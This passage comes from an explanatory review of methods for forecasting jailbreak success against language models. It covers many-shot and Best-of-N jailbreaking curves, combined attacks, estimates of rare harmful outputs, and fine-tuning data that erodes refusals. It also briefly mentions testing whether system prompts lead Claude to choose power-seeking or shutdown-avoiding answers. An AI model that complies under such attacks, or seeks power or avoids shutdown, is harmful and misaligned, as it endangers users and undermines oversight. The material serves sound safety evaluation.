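Anil and colleagues also used the formulas to draw "equivalence" curves, which show how many extra shots a smaller model needs to match a larger one. The curves are useful for describing a family of models, but they come from fits to all the model sizes. The paper reports no test in which the largest model was left out of the fit and its results then predicted.

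The choice of formula could greatly change a prediction about a larger model based on a smaller one. Suppose both models have a starting level of 8 and no floor, and the smaller model has an exponent of 0.3. At 256 shots, the smaller model's NLL is 1.5, so the harmful answer has a probability of 22%. If the larger model has the same exponent, as the double law assumes, the probability is also 22% for that model. If its exponent is instead 0.5, in line with the finding that larger Claude 2.0 models often learned faster from shots, the probability is 61%.

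### Repeated attempts

Researchers have tested forecasts of repeated attempts much more thoroughly. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made many attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with small random changes to the text, image or audio each time. They counted a request as successful once any attempt produced a harmful answer. They then fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the success rate over the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

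| Type of input | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.4 percentage points |
| Images | 6.3 percentage points |
| Audio | 2.5 percentage points |

The forecast error averaged 4.6 points across all models and types of input. The forecasts were checked against attempts that the fit had not used, and they covered 2024 frontier models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The forecasts were accurate for models that ended with low success rates but consistently too low for models that ended with high ones. For GPT-4o, the curve bent slightly downwards on the log-log plot, so the attack improved faster than a power law would predict. The averaging explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that this happens because a lasting power law needs a supply of very hard requests, and a model that has already answered most of the set has few left.

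Grading errors can instead make the curve flatten. Attempts on a request stopped as soon as the automatic grader flagged a success. Human reviewers later overturned some of those successes, but the requests had received no further attempts, so the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off, which wrongly suggested that the attack had reached its limit.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line on a log-log plot works poorly with few samples. The success rates at 10, 20 and 50 attempts all come from the same set of attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. Ordinary regression doesn't account for either problem. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part.

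An example shows how much the last problem can matter. Suppose the share of requests that still hold out after k attempts is

0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2

The first term is larger at the start, and the second is larger later. The share of requests still unsuccessful is 100% after one attempt and 15% after ten. A straight line through those two points predicts a share of 0.05% after 10,000 attempts, but the formula gives 1.6%, about 29 times as much. The line overstates the model's vulnerability, whereas the forecasts for GPT-4o understated it.

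Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, and use that to calculate the expected success rate after any number of attempts. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and choose the shape that makes the observed counts of successes most likely. A request with no successes in 50 attempts is then evidence that its chance is low, but doesn't force the estimate to zero.

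Kazdan and colleagues made forecasts from a total of 10,000 attempts spread over all the requests, and compared them with data from 10,000 attempts per request. Their method matched or outperformed the earlier ones for every model, budget and number of attempts they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier proposed a method based on the distribution of difficulty across requests. On simulated data, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit, but Kazdan and colleagues found that the way it grouped requests into bins biased its estimates.

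They also recommend spending more attempts on the requests that seem hardest. For forecasts of k attempts, their formula for the ideal budget assigns the most attempts to requests with a success chance of 1 in 2k. The most informative requests for predicting the result of 1,000 attempts are therefore those that succeed about once in 2,000. This strategy clearly helped in simulations, but its benefit in real data was hard to separate from that of the rest of the method.

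Two assumptions limit these forecasts. The first is a beta distribution, which implies a power law at large numbers of attempts, whereas Biroli's measurements suggest an exponent that keeps rising. The second is that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, which excludes many-shot prompting and attackers who learn from each refusal.

A forecast for one attack can also fail when that attack is combined with another. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate using only random changes to the prompt. When they added many-shot prompting, they needed 274 attempts to reach the same rate.

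### Rare behaviour among many requests

A model can also fail because millions of users send it different requests, a few of which happen to be unusually effective. Jones and colleagues tried to predict the most effective request in a large set from a much smaller one. For each request, they measured the probability of a specified harmful output. Their method has three steps:

1. Rank the tested requests by that probability and keep the top ten.
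2. Fit a line relating the logarithm of a request's rank to a transformed version of its probability.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a larger set.

The line is equivalent to a power law in which every tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces the NLL of the harmful output for the most effective request by the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000, the NLL has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. After two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 requests, the NLL would be 3.9, a probability of about 2%.

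Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, then tested them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

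The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that these errors amounted to less than two percentage points.

The forecasts were more accurate in two settings closer to actual use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and in three quarters of cases the method correctly predicted whether that probability would pass 50%.

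In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts (the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 points overall and 14 points when no prompt tested so far had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The 14-point figure is the relevant one for a developer, who needs a forecast only before the failure appears.

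In all of these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users' questions differ from the testers', or when attackers adapt.

### Safety loss before fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the closest thing to a forecast is a ranking. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), researchers rewrote the requests in a dataset in four ways and left the answers unchanged. Before any training, they measured Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's refusal rates on the four versions, which were 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%.

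They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset for 250 steps with identical settings. The datasets ranked in the same order by the earlier measurement as by the harmfulness of the resulting models, and average harmfulness differed by 0.96 points between the two extremes. Training on the unmodified data barely changed harmfulness, from 1.01 to 1.00.

The likely reason is that a dataset full of requests the model would refuse teaches it to comply where it previously did not. The answers, number of examples and amount of training were the same for every dataset, so the experiment isolates this effect well. But it involved one model and one training run per dataset, and the researchers used the measurement to construct the datasets. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The researchers also predicted only the order,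 not how harmful each model would become.

Other methods score individual examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples that would change the model's weights much as harmful ones would. After training on them, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. *DataShield* (2026) scores examples by how far they shift the model's activations in a direction associated with compliance. It tested the scores by fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, and found that its method identified damaging data better than existing methods in most settings.

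Unlike the overlap score, these rankings are available before training, but they do not provide a curve. A developer who learns that a customer's dataset ranks among the riskiest tenth still cannot tell whether training on it would raise the harmful response rate to 10% or 70%, or how many passes over the data would be safe. Rankings can also fail on new data and training methods, as Guan and colleagues' ranking did when another group tested it on sets of 1,000 examples.

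A researcher could turn a ranking into a forecast by fine-tuning a model on several datasets, fitting a curve that relates the datasets' scores to the resulting harm, and publishing predictions for new datasets before training on them. The training settings would have to stay the same throughout.

### What a developer could use today

The safest use of a fitted curve is to compare two defences on the same model and behaviour. The developer measures the NLL of the same harmful answers at the same numbers of shots, with and without the defence, and checks whether the starting level, the exponent or the floor has changed. This requires no extrapolation within the measured range, but the same formula must fit both versions of the model, and heavy training can change the shape of the curve as well as its constants.

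Estimating a safe context length is riskier. If the curve has no floor, the number of shots at which the NLL will reach a chosen limit is

longest tested prompt × (NLL at that length / limit)^(1/α)

Suppose the longest test uses 64 shots, at which a compliant opening has an NLL of 9.2 (a probability of 0.01%), and the developer wants to keep the NLL above 4.6 (1%). If the exponent is 0.25, the NLL falls to that limit at 1,024 shots. If the true exponent is 0.275, it does so at about 800 shots, and if it is 0.225, at about 1,400. A 10% error in the exponent changes the number of shots by roughly 20% to 35%, even when the power law is exactly right.

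The average NLL can also hide the worst cases. If half the requests have a 10% chance of a compliant opening and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average NLL is 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance, but the model will comply with about 5% of requests. A developer should therefore look at the most vulnerable requests separately and measure the probability of a compliant opening rather than of a full-length answer.

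Developers can often avoid forecasting, because measuring NLL takes little enough compute that they can usually test prompts that fill the whole context window. They need to extrapolate when they plan to extend the window beyond what the current model can read, but the longer window may require new training that changes the curve's constants.

For a fixed set of requests and a known attack, a developer can reasonably estimate the success rate of repeated attempts for ten times as many attempts as were tested. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring a deployed model with their method, by tracking the highest probability of a harmful output so far and forecasting how many more requests the model can handle at low risk. New data would correct the forecast as users' behaviour changed.

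They also used the forecast to choose between a cheap model and a more capable one, costing 10 to 100 times as much, for generating test requests. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. A wrong choice wastes some computing time, so a modest improvement over guessing is useful, but deciding whether to release a model would need a more reliable forecast.
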